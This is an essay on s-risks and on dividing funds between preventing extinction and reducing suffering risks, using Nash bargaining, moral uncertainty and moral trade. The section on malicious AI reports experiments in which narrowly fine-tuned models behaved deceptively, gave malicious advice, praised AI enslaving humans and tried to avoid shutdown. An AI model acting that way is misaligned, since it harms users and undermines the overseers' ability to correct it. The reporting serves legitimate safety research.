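The argument for slowing AI development is that haste is dangerous. Gloor thinks AI policy is especially valuable on a downside-focused view because it can prevent arms races, and he expects that extra time to think would also help people with other values. A slowdown could backfire if only the most careful developers took part and others overtook them. It would also leave more time for a pandemic or nuclear war before advanced AI arrives. That added danger matters a great deal to people who put survival first, but it barely raises the chance of an s-risk.

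Protecting digital minds would directly reduce the suffering of subroutines and simulated people, but Tomasik worries that concern for such minds could make some near misses worse. He uses cows as an example. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a system might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. If people persuaded AI developers to care about cows, a system that tried and failed to create happy minds might create 28 suffering cows in place of each suffering human. Digital minds might need even less computation than cows.

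The same problem could affect any attempt to make AI systems care about suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Concern for suffering could at best prevent that millionth, while an error that reversed its sign could produce the maximum. If concern for suffering created more than a one in a million chance of such a reversal, it would do more harm than good. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't claim to know the answer. He is more confident about encouraging people to care about suffering and research it than about writing that concern into an AI system's goals. Laws against mistreating digital minds also seem safer than instructing AI systems to create happy ones, because such laws can protect existing minds without requiring anyone to create more.

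### Bargaining between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering are small organisations that concentrate on s-risks. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. In its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center for Reducing Suffering asked for $200,000 to expand research and outreach. It had also enlarged its team and opened applications for a second introductory fellowship on s-risks.

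One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two main research programmes is about conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may commit before discovering that their demands total 120%. If neither successor can back down, they may fight.

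A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the two sides bargain that leaves both better off than their original strategies would have, whatever those strategies were. For example, they could agree to simulate a war if talks fail and accept the result. If a real war would destroy 40% of what they were fighting over, the simulated winner would get all of it instead of the remaining 60%, and the loser would be no worse off than after a real defeat.

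Another method is to give a successor a surrogate goal, which it cares about slightly more than the original goal. A system that wants to prevent suffering might build a successor that is even more averse to the destruction of some worthless crystals. Rivals would then threaten the crystals instead, and if one carried out its threat, nobody would suffer. The successor would concede as much as the original system would have, so its rivals would have no reason to object.

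These methods don't require the two sides to agree on what is fair, but they could still fail. If conflict becomes less harmful, each side may be tempted to demand more, and its rival may refuse to take part unless it can check that the other side hasn't done so. The two sides might also insist on different methods. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, so his research matters mainly in cases where an early mistake would otherwise prevent them from doing so.

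Such a mistake could come from an ordinary safety rule. Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve. The system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case, which he thinks would add very little risk of misalignment. Developers would still have to make sure that a misaligned system couldn't use the exception to change its other values.

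He plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. His *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) explains how to run such tests and what should count as a clear failure. He expects that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how much we can learn about later models from today's. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), a staff shortage is holding this work back.

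### Experiments on malicious AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk's other main programme studies personas, which are groups of related traits that language models learn from their training text. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) argues that if AI systems end up misaligned, they had better be indifferent to people than sadistic or spiteful. Researchers therefore want to know what produces malicious traits.

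A narrow change in training can make a language model misaligned more broadly. In one experiment summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. In some cases, up to 50% of responses were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the models had learned from the apparent intention to deceive rather than from the code itself.

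Even harmless cheating can have a similar effect. Mia Taylor and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of AI systems exploiting flaws in the grading of small tasks, such as writing poems. They trained four models on these examples, and one of them, GPT-4.1, wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only on expressions of unpopular taste in subjects such as music and architecture. It then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions Betley's team had used.

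These results suggest that malice, as well as indifference, can appear by accident. They also make Tomasik's reversed sign a little less far-fetched, since a model that has learned what people consider good has also learned what they consider evil. But the models trained on insecure code were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well, and a chatbot that occasionally gives hateful answers is very different from a powerful system with a lasting goal of making others suffer.

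Tan and colleagues developed inoculation prompting, a simple way to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait. In the training examples, they explicitly instruct the model to show the trait, then they remove the instruction when they test the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. With an instruction stating that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced the broad misalignment that follows narrow training. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the trait, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

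Later work found that prompts resembling the training instruction can bring the unwanted trait back, and that the method can also weaken traits developers want to keep. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced both problems by training the model on examples they were confident were safe, under a variety of ordinary prompts. These examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The unwanted trait then appeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data.

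Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke found another problem when they examined seven versions of the method. A model may seem to have avoided a bad trait only because it has learned to show that trait when given the training prompt. Varying the prompt's wording made the desired traits carry over more to ordinary use, but also the unwanted ones.

In *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025), Warncke, Riché and Tan acknowledge that powerful AI systems may have traits unlike any human personality, and that intensive training may produce certain traits whatever persona a model starts with. They are betting that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, and say they know of no other experiments much more likely to apply to future systems.

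The organisation has also tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other situations. This test is more relevant to the danger of conflict between AI systems than those that trained models on insecure code or unpopular music, but the organisation had not published the results by December 2025. In mid-2026 it decided to narrow its research on personas to malevolent ones.

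## How should resources be divided when people weigh suffering differently?

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on two goals, preventing extinction and reducing s-risk. Its trustees agree on what spending on each goal would achieve but not on how much the results matter. They settle on a weight of 0.75 for preventing extinction and 0.25 for reducing s-risk. The right split then depends on how fast returns diminish and on what the trustees mean by the weights.

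### One budget, two goals

Assume that a dollar buys the same amount of progress towards either goal, and let x be the share of the budget that goes to preventing extinction. With constant returns, the weighted sum of progress is

0.75x + 0.25(1 − x)

Moving a dollar from s-risk reduction to extinction prevention always raises this sum, so extinction prevention gets the whole budget. S-risk reduction would get it instead if it were more than three times as effective.

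Now suppose that progress grows with the square root of spending, so it takes four times the money to make twice the progress. The weighted sum becomes

0.75√x + 0.25√(1 − x)

Total weighted progress is highest when the next dollar adds the same weighted progress to either goal. This happens when √x is three times √(1 − x), where x is the share of the money spent on extinction risk. The split is then nine to one, so $90 million goes to extinction risk and $10 million to s-risk.

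The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule for negotiations. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, compared with what they would have without an agreement. In the weighted version, we raise each gain to the power of that party's weight. If the foundation would otherwise spend nothing, the trustees maximise

(√x)^0.75 × (√(1 − x))^0.25

which gives $75 million to extinction and $25 million to s-risk.

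| Extinction / s-risk | Progress on extinction | Progress on s-risk | Weighted sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.791 | 0.721 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.755 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains, which is the same as maximising the weighted sum of their logarithms, so only proportional changes count. Moving from 90/10 to 75/25 cuts progress on extinction by 9% but raises progress on s-risk by 58%. The Nash rule would give 75/25 even with constant returns, where maximising the weighted sum of the gains themselves would give everything to one goal.

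Another difference between the rules is that only the weighted sum needs a common unit for the two goals. If people with downside-focused views are right that ten times as much is at stake in s-risk, the best split by the weighted sum changes from 90/10 to 8/92. The Nash split stays at 75/25, because multiplying every gain on one goal by ten multiplies every possible product by the same factor. People who cannot agree on a common unit can therefore still use the Nash rule. But the Nash split also does not depend on effectiveness. If s-risk work achieved twice as much per dollar, the weighted-sum split would move to 69/31 and the Nash split would stay the same.

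In this example, choosing the right formula matters far less than deciding how much is at stake in each goal. The Nash split scores only 2% lower on the weighted sum than the best division.

Preventing extinction may also make s-risks slightly more likely, as the last section explained. If each unit of progress on extinction undid a tenth of a unit of progress on s-risk, the best split under the weighted sum would be 89/11 instead of 90/10. If it undid a whole unit, the best split would be 80/20, and if it undid three units, all the money should go to s-risk.

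### Methods for someone who is unsure which view is right

A single donor can face the same problem. She might think there is a 75% chance that survival should come first and a 25% chance that a downside-focused view is correct. Philosophers have proposed several ways for her to decide.

The simplest method is to act on whichever view she finds most likely, which would send all her money to reducing extinction risk. But the result depends on how she divides up the views. If she splits her 75% for the survival-first view among four versions of it, each gets just under 19%, and the downside-focused view becomes the most likely at 25%. The method also ignores the stakes. She would always follow a view she finds 51% likely over one she finds 49% likely, even if the options are nearly equal on the first view and one of them is terrible on the second.

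The most popular method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The donor rates each option by each moral view, multiplies each rating by her credence in that view, and adds up the results. This treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather, and it corresponds to the weighted sum above. The main objection is that it needs a common scale for views that don't share one. It can also let a very unlikely view dominate. With square-root returns, a donor who gives 1% credence to a view on which s-risk matters 1,000 times as much would spend 99% of her money on s-risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give a similar case in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where a woman is almost sure insects can't suffer but spends nearly all her time and money helping them because there are so many. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't certain that this is a mistake, or that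 any reasonable theory can avoid it.

One way to create a common scale is to stretch or shrink each view's ratings until every view has the same gap between its best and worst options. In an example from the same paper, a grant-maker called Abdullah receives four applications.

| Application | Rating if all animals count | Rating if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
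| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah finds both views equally likely and considers only the first three applications, this method selects the disease programme. Adding the rat experiment widens the scale for the first view so much that the other three applications score almost the same on it. The method then selects the cash transfers, even though the only change was adding an application he would never fund. He can prevent this by setting the scale using only options that aren't worse than some alternative on both views.

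In the moral parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom and others, the donor imagines a parliament where each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe it as treating moral theories like delegates who decide together. The objection is that this leaves the rules unclear, and the rules determine the result. Under majority voting, the 75% bloc would win every vote. A commenter in the forum thread *Propose a debate topic* makes this point and suggests choosing one delegate at random and carrying out that delegate's wishes. With square-root returns, the survival bloc could then expect 0.75 units of progress on its goal and the s-risk bloc 0.25. Both would prefer a guaranteed 75/25 split, which gives them 0.87 and 0.50, so they have a reason to negotiate before the draw.

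Rethink Priorities has built a parliament tool with several such rules. One rule maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied view and would divide the foundation's money equally, whatever weight each view has. The commenter objects that anyone could exploit this rule by inventing an absurd theory with a tiny probability and a large demand.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore the weighted Nash rule as a precise form of bargaining between moral views. Its weakness is that the result depends on a fallback, the outcome if there is no agreement. In a real negotiation, the circumstances determine the fallback, but a person weighing her own moral views has to choose one. If the fallback is to spend nothing, the split is 75/25. If it is the random delegate, the split is about 85/15, because the survival bloc has more to lose from an agreement that favours the other side.

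The Nash rule also treats chance oddly. With constant returns, it rates a 75/25 split no higher than a lottery with a 75% chance that all the money goes to reducing extinction risk and a 25% chance that it all goes to reducing s-risk. Few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that in such cases either returns diminish, which already justifies splitting, or splitting isn't better.

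Results can also change when the donor considers two decisions together. In another of their examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to prevent extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and commonsense morality, on which the killing matters much more. If she takes the decisions separately, under the rule she should toss a coin for each, even the killing. If she takes them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to prevent extinction, which is almost ideal on both views. Nobody can consider every decision in life at once, so this sensitivity is a serious practical problem. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness, but in the published version they left open which approach was better.

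### Dividing money between worldviews

Large funders often avoid these calculations by dividing money between worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions. Open Philanthropy has done this under the name "worldview diversification". A funder might spend part of its budget on whatever looks best if the long-term future matters most, and another part on whatever looks best if animals alive today count heavily.

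In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version for individuals. Each moral theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and imaginary agents for the theories then bargain over what to do. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar proposal, in which someone torn between global health and the long-term future gives 60% of her earnings to global health charities.

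The main objection to dividing money by credence is that credence alone is a poor guide to how much money a cause can use. A cause with a quarter of the credence gets a quarter of the money even if its good projects have run out. Separate budgets can also miss projects that help several causes. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million, and the managers of the survival and s-risk budgets would each pay up to $7 million for it. Neither would fund it alone, even though it is worth $14 million to them together. Funders can avoid this by letting managers share costs and trade, but they then need to decide how to divide the gains.

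### Trade between people who disagree

When the disagreement is between people, the fallback is real because each person can spend their own money as they like. Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges that people make because their moral views differ. Like ordinary trade, moral trade can leave both sides better off by their own standards.

Suppose Anna puts survival first, Ben has a downside-focused view, and each has $10,000. The ratings below are invented, and each person uses their own scale.

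| Use of the money | Anna's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anna funds refuges | 10 | −2 |
| Anna funds alignment research with precautions against near misses | 9 | 4 |
| Ben campaigns against settling space | −6 | 5 |
| Ben funds research on cooperation between AI systems | 3 | 4.5 |

If Anna and Ben act separately, Anna funds refuges and Ben campaigns against settling space, which gives Anna a total of 4 and Ben 3. If they agree to switch to their second choices, Anna's total rises to 12 and Ben's to 8.5. Both gain, so they don't have to agree on whose units are larger.

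Ord recognises two problems of trust. Anna needs to know that Ben will keep his side of the bargain and that he would not have funded research on cooperation without it. The second is harder to check. If Ben had already lost interest in his campaign, Anna would be giving up her first choice for nothing.

Brian Tomasik applies similar reasoning to contests over the whole future. Suppose the survival camp has a 75% chance of deciding how people settle space, and the downside-focused camp has a 25% chance. If each rates its own ideal future at 1 and the other's at 0, the contest has an expected value of 0.75 for the survival camp and 0.25 for the downside-focused camp. A large, flourishing civilisation with strict protections against suffering might be worth 0.95 to the survival camp and 0.8 to the other. Both should prefer this compromise to the contest, even before counting the waste of fighting.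 But if the survival camp had a 96% chance of winning, it would have no selfish reason to agree. Compromise therefore has the best prospects while neither side is sure who will hold power.

### Why leave extinction work alone?

Someone who thinks that survival is bad in expectation could still decide not to campaign against programmes that prevent extinction. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor suggests that morality may include both care for others and respect for their goals. Even if a person's care is entirely downside-focused, most people want humanity to continue, and respecting their goals means not working against them. Extinction would also kill everyone alive, including many people's families, so people can oppose it without wanting a vast future. Gloor has the impression that most people who study population ethics end up strongly opposed to extinction,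 and he thinks a fair compromise can include work to prevent it.

In a 2025 forum debate, John Salter said he thought the far future would be bad on average on its present course. When asked why he didn't then try to make extinction more likely, he answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying or killing. Michael St Jules pointed out that people can argue against funding work they consider harmful without breaking any such rule. So a downside-focused person who refrains from honest criticism is making a real concession, and might reasonably hope for something in return.

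Gloor thinks people who find downside-focused views plausible should offset some of the expected harm from work to prevent extinction by funding targeted work on s-risks. In the last section's example, a relative reduction of about 1.1% in the chance of an s-risk offset a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. If that increase cost $100 million and $5 million of s-risk research could offset it, the total cost would rise by 5%. Nobody can yet measure either effect, so in practice the two sides would have to agree on a share of spending.

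Survival-first funders could also offer changes that barely hinder their own goals, such as choosing alignment projects with precautions against near misses, or preferring vaccines to refuges where the two look about equally good. They should be more careful about paying people to stop campaigning, since that would reward anyone who threatened to start. Offering to fund useful research by both critics and supporters doesn't create that incentive.

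### What both sides can support

For a community that is evenly unsure between the two kinds of view, Gloor proposes a portfolio with many measures that both sides value and few that harm one side without a much larger benefit to the other. The table lists his main candidates, with reasons that draw on the last section.

| Measure | Reason for people who put survival first | Reason for people with downside-focused views |
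|---|---|---|
| AI alignment with precautions against the worst failures | Lower risk of losing control | Fewer near misses |
| Policy to prevent AI arms races | Fewer rushed and unsafe systems | Less conflict and fewer threats |
| International cooperation | Lower risk of war | Less hostile politics later |
| Better decisions by institutions | Earlier response to new dangers | Earlier response to new sources of suffering |
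| Concern for animals and digital minds | Better lives if humanity survives | Fewer neglected victims |

Support for preventing suffering also depends on the method. If 99% of individuals in some future would flourish and 1% would suffer terribly, almost everyone would welcome a measure that helps the 1% without affecting the rest, but only people with strongly downside-focused views would welcome one that prevents the whole future.

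Gloor also suggests that people could support what they would value after long reflection, weighting each view by their chance of adopting it. They would then have less reason to fight for their current view. But they would need some idea of where reflection leads, and people who feel certain of their view might see no reason to agree.

Compromise depends on finding an option that both sides rate fairly highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with a choice between two options, one worth 1 to the first side and 0 to the second, and the other worth the reverse. If those are the only options and the fallback is worth nothing to either side, the Nash rule recommends a lottery in which each side'schance of getting its preferred option equals its weight. If a third option worth 0.7 to each side is added, the rule recommends that option for any weights between 0.3 and 0.7.

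Some disputes have no such middle option. Suppose a refuge's only effect would be to help civilisation recover, which one side thinks is good and the other thinks is bad. Building half a refuge or drawing lots wouldn't resolve the conflict, so they would have to trade over something else. Even that may fail if one side has nothing the other wants. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering can't accept a happier future in exchange for more s-risk, though she could accept a larger reduction in s-risk elsewhere. If the two sides share values but forecast the future differently, they need evidence more than a bargain.

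### The Existential Choices debate

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on a closely related question from 17 to 23 March 2025. According to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, participants marked on a scale how far they agreed or disagreed that, on the margin, it is better to reduce "the chance of our extinction" than to increase "the value of futures where we survive". *Best of*, the organiser's summary of the week, shows the final vote as an image.

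The votes are hard to interpret because people understood the statement differently, so two people with the same priorities could have voted at opposite ends of the scale. The organisers used "our" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which can include AI, so it might not count as extinction if misaligned AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation. William MacAskill therefore warned that most AI safety work belonged under improving the future. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), where participants explained their votes, Owen Cotton-Barratt said AI risk deserved the most attention and voted against the statement for this reason. William Kiely ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly with the statement.

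Estimates of the risk varied for the same reason. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), one participant put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth will die out this century at well below 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at roughly 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn gave about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence will wipe out the biosphere unless governments stop its development. He doubted that the AI systems left behind would count as life or matter morally.

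Many who favoured work on preventing extinction thought it was easier to make progress on. Buck, a Forum user, considered improving good futures more important but much less tractable. The organiser, Toby Tremlett, worried about imposing today's values on later generations, since he would probably object to visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago. He thought that most moral views recommend preventing extinction, and he knew of no other way to shape the future that had such wide support. Tyler John was harsher, describing attempts to change humanity's long-term course as power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this description cynical and oversimplified.

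MacAskill answered that wide support is also a reason to expect others to pay. He estimated that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. But hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people use resources outside the Solar System well. He conceded that improving the future looks hard, but said he had once thought the same about preventing an AI takeover, and years of research and new organisations had proved him wrong. Other participants doubted the trillion-dollar figure because it relies on the value of a statistical life, which governments designed for much smaller decisions. Even if the figure is far too high, his argument works as long as governments will eventually spend much more on survival than on the quality of the distant future.

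People with downside-focused views mostly disagreed with the statement. One participant sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, under which reducing suffering takes priority, argued that the future's high value was an assumption that needed evidence. Another thought work to prevent extinction could easily be harmful, but was very unsure whether anyone could improve the distant future. The philosopher David Mathers wrote that he had no idea which side was right, and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective.

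Some participants objected to the choice itself. jackva, another Forum user, argued that few programmes differ predictably along the dimension being debated, and that discussing a trade-off between extinction and other losses could alienate potential allies. Peter Wildeford noted that much policy work addresses many threats at once, most of which would not kill everyone. These are good reasons not to base a budget on the vote. They apply less to people choosing between, for example, refuges and research on AI conflict, because those programmes do differ in that way. The participants were also users of one forum, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider public would accept.

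### How much money goes to each goal

Work aimed specifically at s-risks receives very little money. Fundraising appeals by the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering totaled only $600,000. These appeals don't cover the groups' complete budgets, but they indicate the size of the field. Open Philanthropy alone, which gives away several hundred million dollars a year, put 22.4% of its 2024 grant money into AI risks and biosecurity. That would be about $90 million if its grants totaled $400 million.

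A large funding gap between extinction work and s-risk work doesn't prove that funders neglect s-risks. Suppose, as a rough guess, that dedicated s-risk work received $2 million a year and extinction work received $100 million. With square-root returns and equal effectiveness, maximizing the weighted sum would produce this division if s-risk had a weight of about 12%. Weighted Nash bargaining would produce it with a weight of only 2%. Someone who gives s-risk a weight of 25% should therefore want more money for it under either method.

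The comparison also leaves out money that serves both goals. Much of the spending on AI safety could reduce s-risk, especially if it pays for precautions against near misses or prevents arms races. If a tenth of a $90 million budget went to such work, the $9 million would be several times the guess for spending on dedicated s-risk research. Funders could therefore do a great deal about s-risk by changing which AI safety projects they support. This may also be faster than expanding the specialist organisations, since the Center on Long-Term Risk is already short of staff.
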